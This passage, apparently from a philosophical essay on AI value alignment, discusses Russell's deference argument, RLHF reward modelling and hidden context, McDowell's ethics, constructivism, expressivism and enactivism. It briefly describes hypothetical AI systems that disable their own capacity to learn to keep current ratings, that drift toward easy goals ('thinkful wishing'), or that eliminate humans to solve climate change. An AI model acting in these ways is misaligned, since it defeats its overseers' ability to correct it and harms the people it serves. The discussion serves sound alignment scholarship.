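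Russell's main argument for the uncertainty is that it gives a machine a reason to defer. Suppose a hospice system has drafted a message telling the man's daughter his prognosis. It estimates a 60% chance that sending the message would be worth 10 to the people concerned and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10. Sending it at once has an expected value of 2. If the system shows the message to the nurse first, and she stops it exactly when it would do harm, the expected value is 6. The system therefore does better by letting her stop it.

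The argument holds only if the nurse is fairly reliable and the system stays uncertain. If she were wrong 40% of the time, asking her would be worth 2, no better than sending the message without asking. If the system were 95% sure that the message was good, sending it would be worth 9, while asking a nurse who is wrong 10% of the time would be worth only 8.5. A system might become confident too early because its designers left the right reward function off its list of candidates, and it would then have no reason to ask.

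Even so, this is an improvement on a machine that maximises its present score. Soares points out that if such a machine rated smiling dolls highly, and predicted that more training would lower that rating, it might remove its own capacity to learn. A machine that treats its current ratings as guesses would instead treat further training as useful information. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, imagines telling a machine to realise whatever values he has described in a sealed envelope. Petersen (2020) explains in *Machines learning values* that the machine would have little incentive to harm people along the way, because it would judge it fairly probable that doing so violated those values. Learning more about Bostrom would change its guesses about the values but not its goal. The machine is restrained because it doesn't know what the envelope contains, but the example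 assumes that somebody has already written the contents down.

Petersen is less comfortable about what happens when the guesses change. A system that revises its view of the goal in light of its circumstances will tend to expect higher scores if it settles on an easy goal. He calls this "thinkful wishing" and compares it to deciding that grapes out of reach were probably sour anyway.

### Reward models from comparisons

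People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not produce. It is hard to show a simulated robot with an inhuman body how to do a backflip, but easy to say which of two attempts looks more like one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such comparisons to train systems, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The paper describes the method as an instance of the cooperative game in which the human can only state preferences.

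Their method runs three processes at once. A policy, the part of the system that chooses actions, acts in its environment and adjusts to earn more predicted reward. A person watches pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. A reward model, which predicts these judgements, adjusts its scores to fit all the comparisons so far and passes the new scores to the policy. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach the backflip. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and the system relied on the reward model's predictions for the rest.

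To turn comparisons into scores, Christiano and colleagues use a formula that goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the noisy-rational formula with two options and β set to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

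Suppose raters compare two replies to the dying man. The tactful reply asks what has been on his mind, and the blunt one gives him the number. If 80% of raters prefer the tactful reply, the odds are 4 to 1 in its favour, and the best-fitting scores are ln 4 apart, or about 1.39. Only the gap matters, because adding the same amount to both scores changes no prediction. Its size also depends on what the designers assume about mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random. On that assumption, an observed 80% means that attentive raters prefer the tactful reply about 83% of the time, and the gap grows to ln 5, or about 1.61.

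Suppose an equally large group of raters judges replies for patients who have asked for frankness, and 80% of them prefer the blunt reply. Their answers alone would give a gap of 1.39 in the other direction. If the designers pool both groups' answers and the reward model's input doesn't show which patients asked for frankness, each reply wins half of its comparisons and the gap is zero, so the model learns neither group's clear preference. Training a policy on these scores would not favor either reply for any patient.

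Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call information of this sort hidden context: anything that affects people's judgements but does not reach the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, the instructions they received and the day of the week. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. If the first hospice group has four times as many raters as the second, the tactful reply wins 68% of the pooled comparisons, and a policy that maximises the score will give it to everybody, including patients who asked for frankness.

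Borda count does not account for how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the students come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If these students make up 80% of users and lose one point each from seeing this information, while the other 20% gain ten each, including it is better on average by 1.2 points per user but loses four comparisons out of five. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that raters can have an incentive to misstate their preferences to sway the result, as voters sometimes do.

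One remedy is to have the model predict a range of scores for each reply. In the hospice example, a single score cannot distinguish raters who are all indifferent from two groups who firmly disagree, but a spread of scores can. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data that mixed comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness. Their method detected the hidden context, and penalising replies with widely spread scores made the model much less likely to favour harmful answers that users had obtained by exploiting the conflict between the two aims. A wide spread does not show which patient wants frankness, so the designers have to include the patient's request in the data. A reward model given that request can learn both gaps. The zero in the example comes from missing information, so it does not prove that the raters' values cannot be learned.

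The treatment of incomparable options is harder to fix with more data. Christiano and colleagues let people say that two clips were equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or that they could not compare them, in which case the comparison was left out of the database. If a nurse thinks that neither of two choices is better and that they are not equally good, that judgment would therefore not affect the reward model.

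### What researchers use now, and what they assume

Of these methods, RLHF is the one that shaped chatbots. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite ChatGPT and Claude as models trained with feedback from human evaluators. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that RLHF still typically fits a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, and argues that every such objective is in effect a rule for collective decisions, whether or not its designers intended it to be one. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Smart and colleagues also describe a move away from human raters towards synthetic data and language models that act as judges, and Anthropic trains Claude partly on written principles. These accounts describe common practice and are weaker evidence about how any one company trained its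 latest model.

Smart and colleagues give the fullest picture of what researchers in this tradition assume. They found their 94 papers by starting with four well-known ones, including the one by Christiano and colleagues, and collecting 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citations and kept those that dealt seriously with value alignment. Most of the 94 left values undefined and used preferences instead, and 87% used utility maximisation, which means training a system to make a single score as large as possible. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that utility maximisation is inherent in RLHF, so such a high figure is unsurprising in a sample built around RLHF.

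The annotators agreed on utility maximisation 84% of the time, but only about half the time on whether a paper treated values as static. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.13 for the question about static values. The figures for preferences and utility are therefore much more reliable than the one for static values. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of about 85%, but the fifteen questions in their table average about 70%.

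They conclude that anyone who optimises preferences is committed to a view of values as individual, rational, static and reducible to a single scale, but this overstates what researchers believe. One paper in their sample says there is "no need to solve human values" before aligning a model well enough to avoid catastrophe, and a researcher can use a score as a tool without thinking that values are scores. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala supports value learning but argues that preference is an inadequate definition of value. He proposes that values are mental representations that encode what the brain has learned to find rewarding. But the machine optimises the score whatever its designers believe, so their doubts affect its behaviour only if they change the training.

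Researchers also disagree about how much the method can achieve. Smart and colleagues quote a 2018 paper on reward modelling which claims that, with enough feedback, the approach will work for any ethical paradigm and any legal or social framework. Four years later, the researchers who applied RLHF to GPT-3 wrote that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values.

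## Ethical judgement as a practical perspective

Value learning methods all produce a general formula that scores each option the night nurse might take. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) doubts that any formula could contain what a kind person knows. Moral theories usually begin with principles of right conduct and define virtue as a disposition to follow them, but McDowell begins with the virtuous person and explains right conduct by what that person would see is called for.

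### Seeing what a situation requires

On McDowell's account, a kind person can reliably tell when a situation requires kindness, and that requirement is her whole reason for acting. He compares this ability to perception and counts what it yields as knowledge. A kind nurse doesn't need the word "kind" and may think only that sitting down with a patient is the thing to do. But if she sat down to impress a supervisor, she would not be showing kindness.

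The nurse also needs more than concern for people's feelings. Suppose the daughter begs her to hide the prognosis, but the man has clearly asked for it and has a right to know. A nurse guided by that concern alone might give in to the daughter and wrong him. McDowell treats the virtues as aspects of one complex sensitivity because nobody can be properly kind without also being able to tell when fairness matters more.

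He illustrates this sensitivity with someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend. Her action makes sense given her concern for her friends and the fact that this one is in trouble. But people have many concerns, and most situations contain facts that could engage several of them, so something must explain why she acted on this one. McDowell explains it by salience, meaning that she sees her friend's trouble as the fact that matters here. Similarly, the nurse cares about both candour and comfort at each bedside, but the man's fear stands out at one and the journey of the woman's sister at the other.

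A ranking of concerns, perhaps with a different order for each type of situation, would explain the same choices without appealing to perception. McDowell thinks nobody could write one that covered every case. He takes this thesis of uncodifiability from Aristotle's remark that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. However subtle the code, its author will meet cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong to her, even though she hasn't changed her mind.

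McDowell also denies that a virtuous person reaches a verdict by weighing reasons. Suppose the nurse's shift is over and she badly wants to go home. If she weighs this wish against the man's fear and decides to stay, Aristotle would call this continence, which falls short of virtue. For a fully virtuous nurse, the man's fear silences the wish, so in this situation she doesn't count it as a reason at all. The size of a danger still helps to determine whether courage requires someone to face it, but once courage does require that, the danger gives a brave person no reason to run.

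This helps McDowell answer an objection. Two nurses could look at the same frightened man and only one might sit down, which suggests that acting takes a desire as well as perception. McDowell replies that the other nurse doesn't fully see what the first sees, because her wish to leave clouds her perception. The reply is hard to test, since any failure to act would count as evidence of clouded perception. He claims only that such cases are no reason to dismiss his account out of hand.

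McDowell offers little direct argument for uncodifiability, which he thinks should be plain to "an unprejudiced eye". But a utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, has a formula and can say our intuitions are wrong when they conflict with it. McDowell mostly argues against one reason for resisting the thesis, the assumption that people can't apply a concept consistently unless a rule guides them.

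### The number series

His argument comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. A teacher tells a pupil to start at 2 and keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he is going on in the same way.

The teacher meant the nth number in the series to be 2n throughout. The pupil's answers fit another rule, which gives 2n for the first 500 numbers and 4n − 1000 after that. The two rules agree on the first 500 numbers, so nothing the pupil had written by then could show which rule he was following.

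McDowell argues that we can't support our confidence that a normal pupil will write 1002 by supposing that his grasp of the rule is a mental mechanism that will produce the number when the time comes. The only evidence for this mechanism is a finite stretch of behaviour, along with remarks such as "I'm adding 2 each time", which the deviant pupil could also have made. Introspection doesn't help either, because the deviant pupil could have sworn beforehand that he would never depart from the rule.

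McDowell wants us to keep this confidence but change our idea of what it rests on. He quotes the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who says that people extend words to new cases in the same way because they share interests, feelings, a sense of humour and a sense of what is similar to what. Cavell adds that nothing deeper guarantees that they will. McDowell calls the reaction to this thought vertigo, and he calls the picture of rules as rails that keep us on track a "consoling myth".

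McDowell imagines a pupil who writes 1002 and 1004 as expected but feels detached from what he is doing, as if sheer habit had taken over from his reason. We are confident that this won't happen either, so we also expect something of the pupil beyond the right numbers.

If even arithmetic depends on a shared sense of what counts as the same, the nurse needs no formula to be consistent when she calls a blunt answer unkind at one bedside and kind at the other. She may run out of arguments with a colleague and say "Don't you see?" McDowell rejects the common assumption that either she must then have an unstated rule that would settle the matter or there is nothing to be right about. She can still describe the man's evening more fully or explain the point of calling something unkind, and these are reasons even though they don't compel agreement as a proof does.

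The number series does not show that ethics has no formula, because arithmetic depends on shared responses and still has formulas. McDowell himself notes that mathematics has no hard cases of the kind ethics has. Ethics can be learned even if it can't be codified. Pupils pick up a concept from a few examples and some talk about them, and McDowell thinks their success would be even more puzzling if they had to guess a hidden formula. A machine that learns from examples doesn't need a written principle either, so uncodifiability alone doesn't prevent it from classifying cases as the nurse does. But McDowell explains the pupils' success by their common human nature and shared forms of life, and a machine may have neither.

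### Values that need a sensibility

McDowell is a cognitivist. He thinks people can know moral truths, though they need a suitable sensibility to see them. In *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), he defends this position against the error theorist J. L. Mackie. Mackie thought values would be very strange, since they would exist independently of us and yet move anyone who noticed them to act.

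McDowell agrees with Mackie that ordinary moral thought treats values as part of the world, but he thinks Mackie models them on the wrong kind of quality. We can say what it is for a table to be square without mentioning how squareness looks. To be red, however, is roughly to be disposed to look red to normal people in good light. A red coat is still red in a dark cupboard, but nobody could understand what redness is without some idea of how red things look. McDowell suggests that values are real in a similar way.

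McDowell points out a limit to the comparison with colour. A red coat merely causes people to see red, whereas a dangerous animal merits fear. Someone terrified of a harmless moth is responding badly, and other people can explain why. Values resemble danger in this respect, so a survey of reactions to an action would not settle whether it was unkind. López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, argues that McDowell's reply to Mackie vindicates realism but fails to answer Mackie on one interpretation, and answers him but puts realism in doubt on another.

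David Wiggins developed a closely related view in *A Sensible Subjectivism?* (1987). He proposed, roughly, that a thing is good if it makes a certain sentiment of approval appropriate. This is circular if approval is appropriate only towards good things. Wiggins accepts the circle because he wants to explain the concept of goodness by showing how it is connected to people's sentiments, not to define it in other terms. On his account, properties and responses come in pairs, and people refine them together. As people learn to notice new differences between things, their feelings become more discriminating, which helps them notice more.

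McDowell (1988), in *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, uses humour to explain how this could work. If people project a response onto jokes when they call them funny, that response has to be amusement rather than just an inclination to laugh, because people also laugh from embarrassment. But perhaps nobody can say what amusement is except that it is finding something funny. If so, amusement can't explain funniness, because we already need the idea of funniness to understand amusement. McDowell says that such a feature and the sentiment that goes with it are siblings, and neither is the parent of the other. He credits this idea to Wiggins, who calls them "equal and reciprocal partners".

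In Wright's formula, judges either detect a quality or, by judging that something has it, make it so. The sibling view offers a third option, that we can only understand the quality and the response together. A designer who accepted this view could not first measure nurses' feelings as plain psychological data and then derive unkindness from them, because identifying the right feelings already requires understanding unkindness.

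Yao (2024), in *Priorities*, applies a similar argument to Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson's attempt to ground values such as the shameful in emotions that psychologists can study. In their example, Ben is ashamed of his parents, who were poor immigrants, and Beth tells him that he can't help who his parents are. D'Arms and Jacobson think this is the wrong kind of reason, because it doesn't bear on whether shame fits the situation. Yao replies that Beth may be offering an ethical outlook, on which a person's self-respect should depend only on what they are responsible for. Someone with that outlook would think Ben's shame misrepresents his situation.

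Yao's interpretation of Beth is natural, and it suggests that D'Arms and Jacobson have left out part of how people argue about shame. But Yao also claims that any fully external standard will fail, because nobody can grasp a concept like shame without having partly absorbed the values that give it its point. That claim depends on a disputed theory of meaning, which the example of Ben and Beth cannot establish.

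### Deciding what to do

McDowell's critics object that the reasons he describes are incomplete without a foundation in practical reason itself, of the kind Kant attempted. In *Categorical Moral Requirements*, Bakhurst (2022) defends McDowell, arguing that ordinary moral reasons need no such foundation, while Christine Korsgaard, a prominent contemporary Kantian, thinks they do.

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard starts from someone who has to decide what to do. The nurse wants to go home, but she can step back from that desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to leave. She needs an answer she can accept as the person who will act on it. An explanation of why human beings tend to care about the dying could be correct and still leave her wondering whether she has to stay.

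Korsgaard defends a form of constructivism, the view that facts about reasons depend on what follows from the standpoint of someone making practical judgements. She objects that moral realism makes acting well look like applying knowledge. If moral knowledge were a map, a person would still need the ability to use it, which a second map could not supply.

Korsgaard argues that reasons come from practical identities, which are descriptions under which people value themselves, such as nurse, friend or daughter. A nurse who values herself as a nurse can't simply walk out on a frightened patient. But people can give up an identity, and being a gangster is a practical identity too. Korsgaard therefore argues that anyone who acts on reasons is committed to valuing their own humanity, because they treat their ends as worth pursuing and need reasons only because they are reflective human beings.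 She then argues that reasons are by nature shareable, so a person must value other people's humanity as well. Critics have concentrated on this last step, since it isn't obvious that valuing my own capacity to choose commits me to valuing yours.

Sharon Street accepts the starting point but not the moral conclusion. In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), she holds that a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that they have it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgements about reasons. The standards for this scrutiny come with making any judgement about reasons at all. Suppose the nurse says that she has conclusive reason to reach the man's daughter tonight, knows that telephoning is the only way, and denies that she has any reason to telephone. Street would say that the nurse doesn't really judge that she has conclusive reason to reach the daughter,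 because making that judgement involves seeing some reason to take the necessary means.

Standards like this one rule out some combinations of judgements, but they don't give anyone values to start from. A person's starting values come from evolutionary history, upbringing and experience, and what follows from one person's values may not follow from another's. Street accepts the implication that an "ideally coherent Caligula", who values only other people's suffering and makes no mistakes of logic or fact, has most reason to torture people. She adds that real human beings are very unlike him.

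Street's agent resembles Railton's Lonnie in having a fully informed counterpart, but Street and Railton differ on how a person can be mistaken. Railton looks for facts about Lonnie's constitution that explain what would be good for him, and Lonnie could be wrong about these no matter how coherent his opinions were. Street thinks a person can be wrong about their reasons only by standards that their own judgements, together with the facts, commit them to.

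### Attitudes, plans and earned truth

Expressivists explain how moral judgement is connected to action by treating the judgement as a practical state of mind. Simon Blackburn describes a moral sensibility as a tendency to form attitudes in response to features of a situation. The nurse, for example, notices the man's fear and comes to disapprove of a blunt answer. People then talk as if unkindness were a feature of the answer. Blackburn, borrowing from Hume, calls this projecting their attitudes onto the world.

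Allan Gibbard based his 1990 theory on the acceptance of norms, but in *Thinking How to Live* (2003) he based it on plans instead. On the later view, someone who judges that sitting down is the thing to do in the nurse's situation is planning to sit down if ever in it. People can plan for situations they will never face, as when they consider what Caesar should have done at the Rubicon. So two visitors who have never worked a night shift can disagree about what the nurse should do by having conflicting plans for her situation.

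Expressivists have to explain how people can reason with moral judgements. Someone who says "if he is frightened, a blunt answer is wrong" hasn't disapproved of a blunt answer, but together with "he is frightened", the remark implies that a blunt answer is wrong. Peter Geach raised this difficulty in the 1960s. Gibbard's solution is to describe a judgement by the combinations of facts and plans it rules out.

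In a simplified version, the man is frightened or he isn't, and a plan permits a blunt answer or forbids one, which makes four combinations. The conditional rules out the combination in which he is frightened and the plan permits a blunt answer. Learning that he is frightened rules out the two in which he isn't. In the one that remains, the plan forbids a blunt answer, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion or be inconsistent.

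Blackburn also wants to explain why people speak of moral truth. In his quasi-realism, he tries to show that someone who begins with attitudes can earn the right to talk this way. McDowell explains the project by comparing moral attitudes with attitudes to flavours of ice cream, where there isn't much to be right about. Moral sensibilities are different because people approve and disapprove of the sensibilities themselves, and can argue about them. Calling a moral judgement true then means, roughly, that the sensibility behind it stands up to the appropriate criticism. Part of this criticism concerns consistency, and part seems to concern how well the sensibility serves goods such as social order and cooperation.

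Quasi-realists can say that cruelty would still be wrong even if everybody approved of it. On Blackburn's account, this is a further moral judgement expressing opposition to any sensibility that makes the wrongness of cruelty depend on people's approval.

McDowell agrees that truth in ethics must be earned, and he rejects the intuitionist claim that people detect moral facts with a special sense that nobody can explain. He takes seriously MacIntyre's suggestion that modern moral language no longer distinguishes giving someone a reason from manipulating them. McDowell thinks people can meet this threat only by showing that their ethical concepts are rich enough to support real reasons, and that they may use those concepts to show it. A consistent projectivist would instead have to rank sensibilities without relying on the values they supposedly project. McDowell doubts that anyone could do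 this for humour, where the usual outside standards, such as good taste, don't determine how funny a joke is.

Blackburn objects that McDowell leaves out a necessary explanation of how moralising fits into a world that, in Blackburn's view, contains no moral facts. McDowell accepts that it is worth asking how ethics relates to what science describes, and that the benefits of cooperation help explain why people teach their children to have ethical sensibilities. But he sees no reason to assume that science describes all the facts.

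Blackburn's account needs only attitudes and the ordinary facts that prompt them, which is an advantage if he can identify the attitudes independently. He is not surprised that the best words for a reaction are the ones people apply to the things that prompt it. McDowell replies that these words may be the most natural ones, but that Blackburn also needs another way to identify the reaction.

### Could a whole outlook be wrong?

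If people can assess ethical judgements only from within an ethical outlook, it may seem that the outlook as a whole cannot be wrong. At the hospice where all the staff sincerely believe in blunt answers, for example, their shared sensibility would lead them to approve of what they do.

McDowell's view allows for more error than this suggests. The staff have other ethical concepts, such as respect and cruelty, and can use these to criticise their bluntness. They can question any of their verdicts, but they can't suspend all of them at once. McDowell also thinks ethical reality is "immensely difficult to see clearly", partly because selfish fantasy distorts people's vision, so he expects mistakes to be common. In a footnote, he leaves open whether one can ask if a whole moral outlook is objectively the right one.

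Wiggins gives a similar answer to the worry that morality is a human invention. In a passage that *Wiggins on Ethical Objectivity and ‘Des Cannibales’* quotes, he denies that "man is the measure" makes ethical verdicts a matter of stipulation. He also denies that any invented ethos therefore counts as a morality or that one is as good as another.

Expressivists have more difficulty with the objection. A quasi-realist can explain "I might be wrong" as an admission that an improved sensibility would lead me to a different view. Andy Egan argued in 2007 that this explanation fails for a person's most fundamental commitments, the ones that would survive every change the person would count as an improvement. I could think that other people's fundamental commitments were mistaken, but not my own. An expressivist might reply that I can still doubt my present idea of what counts as an improvement,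 but that doubt has to draw on other things I value at the time.

The two constructivists disagree about Caligula. Korsgaard would say that he is mistaken, because acting for reasons already commits him to valuing humanity. Street accepts that a coherent outlook can't be mistaken as a whole. For a realist such as Parfit, that is enough to refute her view. But a realist who calls Caligula mistaken also relies on a moral judgement that Caligula would reject. Realism by itself also wouldn't show the staff of the blunt hospice their error.

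### An observer who knows the perspective

A defender of Firth could try to fit the idea of a practical perspective into Firth's theory. The ideal observer knows the non-moral facts, including how the nurse sees her patients, how she learned to see them that way and what she will do next. If her perspective is one more fact, a well-placed observer can take it into account and work out the right answer.

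Knowing about a perspective is different from having it. Someone may learn which jokes make an audience laugh without finding any of them funny, and an observer could similarly know that the man's fear stands out for the nurse. That might be enough to predict what she will do. McDowell thinks that to see the consistency in a virtuous person's actions, one has to understand "essentially from within" how that person views particular situations. But he allows that someone can appreciate what it is like to be inside a way of thinking without being inside it, if their own is close enough.

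Firth's observer might qualify, since he has a vivid imagination and is otherwise a normal human being. He would then have something like the nurse's sensibility as well as facts about it. McDowell could agree that such an observer would judge well. But he would add that choosing the observer's sensibility already requires an ethical judgement, much as Wright said about morally suitable judges.

Korsgaard answers that even a perfect description of an agent leaves the agent to decide what to do. She asks readers to imagine learning that a device in their brain has programmed every move they will make today. They would still have to decide, and the knowledge would not help, because they can't act by waiting to see what the device makes them do. If an ideal observer told the nurse that he approved of sitting down, she would likewise have to decide whether to give his approval any weight. A Gibbardian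 would say that she already made that decision when she called the observer ideal, since the word expresses a plan to follow his advice.

Street has less reason to deny that an outsider could learn what someone has reason to do. On her theory, the nurse's reasons depend on her own judgements and on what follows from them given the facts. An observer who knew those judgements and the facts could in principle work out what she has reason to do without sharing any of her values. A value learner could aim to do the same, but it would need a separate target for each person and would have to revise it whenever that person's basic judgements changed.

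## The enactive account: values arising from living and interacting

On Street's theory, the nurse's values lie in her judgements, where an observer could in principle find them. Enactivists trace values to the activity of a living body, and hold that things matter to a creature before it judges anything. Their approach took shape in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), in which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch rejected the idea that thinking consists of computing with stored representations of the world. In his *Introduction* to a collection of papers on enactive ethics, Dierckxsens (2022) explains that for enactivists, people know the world by acting in it, for example by looking around, touching things and talking to one another.

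### What matters to a living body

A cell produces its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and those parts keep the production going. It survives only while it regulates what crosses the membrane. Enactivists call such a system autonomous because it maintains itself, and precarious because it would fall apart if it stopped. Some of what happens around the cell helps it continue and some threatens it, so its surroundings are never neutral for it. Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for the way a living being regulates its activity according to these differences.

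In the standard example, bacteria swim towards a higher concentration of sugar. Sugar is food for them because of how they live, which nobody could tell from the molecule alone. Crispin Wright's question of whether judges detect a quality or make it so doesn't apply here, because bacteria don't make judgements. Sugar is good for them because of facts about their organisation, much as Railton held that clear fluids were good for Lonnie because of facts about him, and a biologist can discover those facts from outside. At this level, the enactive account is compatible with a fixed target.

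Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward object that enactivists read human purposes into simple organisms. *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity*, a reply to them, argues that enactivists try to justify this talk of purposes scientifically and, if anything, pay too little attention to human experience. Saying that sugar matters to a bacterium could just mean that sugar helps keep it alive. It is harder to show that anything matters from the bacterium's own point of view, but enactivists need to show this if they claim that caring begins with life itself.

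Mojica (2021), in *The enactive naturalization of normativity*, describes self-maintenance as the basic norm in this approach. Enactivists trace a continuous line from it to cognitive and social norms. A person has to maintain more than a metabolism. The nurse's habits, skills and manner with patients last only while she exercises them, so a rota that leaves no time to sit with anyone threatens part of who she is, even if it does her health no harm. That part of her resembles one of Korsgaard's practical identities, except that she need not step back and endorse it.

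The enactivists Ezequiel Di Paolo and Hanne De Jaegher add that human development is open-ended. What a person has to maintain changes throughout life, largely through other people. A biologist who knows how a bacterium is organised can say what will be good for it tomorrow, but on this view nobody can do the same for the nurse, because what she will care about depends partly on encounters she has not had yet.

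### Meanings that arise between people

In 2007 De Jaegher and Di Paolo introduced the term participatory sense-making for what happens when two such beings meet. Their best-known example is two people walking towards each other in a corridor. Both step to the same side, then both step to the other, and they keep blocking each other as they try to get past. For a moment the interaction sustains itself, though neither person intends or controls it.

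Colombetti and Torrance (2009) call this interaction-autonomy in *Emotion and ethics*, and they think it extends to meanings. Even in the corridor, each person assumes that the other is not an attacker and that pushing past would be rude. How they get past each other confirms or revises these assumptions. An argument between a creationist and a Darwinist could turn hostile or friendly whatever the two had planned, because each responds to the other's stance.

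The hospice conversation has the same structure. The dying man asks for a number, the nurse asks what has been on his mind, and in answering her he may find out that he wants to talk about his daughter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cooperative game assumes the human already knows what she cares about. If De Jaegher and Di Paolo are right, some of what the man wants did not exist until the nurse replied, and a different reply might have led him to want something else.

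Colombetti and Torrance support their account with studies of how people respond to one another's bodies. Dimberg and colleagues showed people a happy or unhappy face for 30 milliseconds, too briefly to see consciously because a neutral face followed for five seconds. The muscles they use to smile or frown still became more active to match the first face. Other studies found that the same brain areas are active when people feel disgust or pain and when they see someone else express it. The psychologist Daniel Stern described a nine-month-old girl who grabbed a toy with a delighted cry. Her mother responded with a shimmy as long and as intense as the cry, matching the girl's excitement without copying what she did.

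These findings make it plausible that people affect each other before they have thought about it. They are weaker evidence that an interaction creates values. Colombetti and Torrance say they do not know how automatic mimicry relates to feeling connected to someone. A twitch of the cheek could be the first sign of sympathy or have nothing to do with it.

### Ethical know-how

If so much passes between people before they deliberate, ethical skill should show in their immediate responses. Varela argued for this in *Ethical Know-How*, which Colombetti and Torrance summarise. He objected to treating ethics mainly as principles that people apply deliberately. His model was closer to someone who sees an accident in the street and rushes to help without thinking. He drew on research into how minds work in concrete situations and, as Dierckxsens notes, on Confucianism, Taoism and Buddhism.

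Such responses are immediate, but people can train them. Colombetti and Torrance describe a Buddhist exercise for cultivating compassion. The practitioner first imagines being in the position of someone wretched, the easiest case, then directs the same feeling towards themselves, a loved one, someone they are indifferent to and finally someone hostile. The aim is for compassion to come more readily when they meet such people.

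Varela shares McDowell's distrust of rules, but he adds that people acquire and exercise ethical knowledge with the whole body and through practice. Reasoning is still useful on this view. After a bad night, the nurse may think hard about what she should have said. Di Paolo and De Jaegher accept that such reflection helps, but they think it is incomplete because it has to abstract from the situation in which she must act.

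### Audrey's two meals

Colombetti and Torrance criticise utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics for focusing on how a single agent should act or what sort of person to be, and for treating life together as the sum of individuals' conduct and character. They want to supplement these theories by judging the interaction itself.

Their main example, from a handbook for carers, is Audrey, who lives in a care home, has advanced dementia and can say only a few phrases. At one meal a care assistant spoons food into her mouth while looking out of the window. Audrey's eyes move from side to side in search of a face. Later that day a volunteer with dyed hair and heavy boots pulls up a stool, sits close and gives her sips of tea. They hold each other's gaze and smile, and when the volunteer strokes her face, Audrey nuzzles in for more.

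Colombetti and Torrance call it superficial to blame the assistant and praise the volunteer, though doing so would be natural. They suggest that the assistant's avoidance and Audrey's failed search for contact made each other worse, perhaps after many earlier meals like this one, and that Audrey and the volunteer together produced the happiness of the other scene. They conclude that people should be slower to blame others and to take credit. They also conjecture that all social interaction may be ethical in nature.

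The example shows how a record can miss what was good or bad about an event. A log of what Audrey ate and drank would leave out nearly everything that distinguishes the two scenes. But the example only weakly supports playing down responsibility, because Audrey could not have done much differently, while the assistant could have turned her head. Janna van Grunsven, who is sympathetic to enactivism, argues that taking part in an interaction makes a person answerable to the other, so the approach should keep individual responsibility. Her position fits this case better, and it fits deliberate cruelty much better, since it would be absurd to describe an assault as a joint product of attacker and victim.

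### Norms, values and moral attunement

Di Paolo and De Jaegher have since tried to say where ethics belongs in enactive theory. They claim only that enaction can contribute to the foundations of ethics. They say it is not itself a theory of ethics, because ethical questions concern the changing practices of actual communities and no theory can fully account for them.

The enactive account draws on a distinction between norms and values made by the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. Norms belong to an existing pattern and keep it going, as a hospital ward's visiting hours do. Values concern how an act makes new patterns possible or prevents them. An act has value through its place in a network of other acts, including other people's, so its value can't be determined from a description of that act alone. The same words may restore a friend's confidence when meant helpfully but destroy it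 when said sarcastically. For Simondon, an immoral act stops other acts from forming a meaningful whole.

The educational philosopher Nel Noddings, whom Di Paolo and De Jaegher quote, says that if a pupil learns the material but comes to hate both it and the teacher, the instruction has succeeded but the education has failed. This would count as success for a system trained to raise test scores. Its designers could add a measure of enjoyment, but Di Paolo and De Jaegher would expect later pupils and teachers to find something else that the measure leaves out.

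Di Paolo and De Jaegher call the skill of noticing what a situation could become moral attunement. People often develop it together, as when members of an oppressed group compare experiences and see a pattern that none of them could see alone. It also requires what De Jaegher calls letting be. An observer can fail at this by forcing someone into a ready-made frame, or by standing back so respectfully that no real contact takes place. They think that medicine and psychology have often made the first mistake with autistic people, treating them as objects of research instead of engaging with them.

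This conflicts with two of the assumptions behind a fixed target. If knowing people well changes both them and the person who gets to know them, their values will change during the process, and an outsider who refuses to be changed will learn less. But the account does not yet provide a way to tell which changes are good, since an apprentice torturer also gains new possibilities. Di Paolo and De Jaegher could reply that torture destroys the possibilities of others, which is true, but that reply depends on a judgement that everyone's possibilities count.

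### A machine that finds the same things relevant

In *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Cannon applies these ideas to machines. He starts by distinguishing solving a problem from solving it in the relevant way. A machine told to solve climate change might get rid of human beings, and nothing in the instruction rules this out. Researchers usually respond by stating the objective better. Cannon connects this habit with definitions of intelligence that take goals as given, such as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's, which measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He thinks even Russell's uncertain machine only moves the specification up a level, since its designers still specify the goal of finding out what people want. Cannon admits he has largely stipulated that existing approaches all rely on specified goals in this way.

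A living being does not need anyone to tell it what the problem is, because its needs determine what is relevant to it. From this Cannon builds an argument in two steps:
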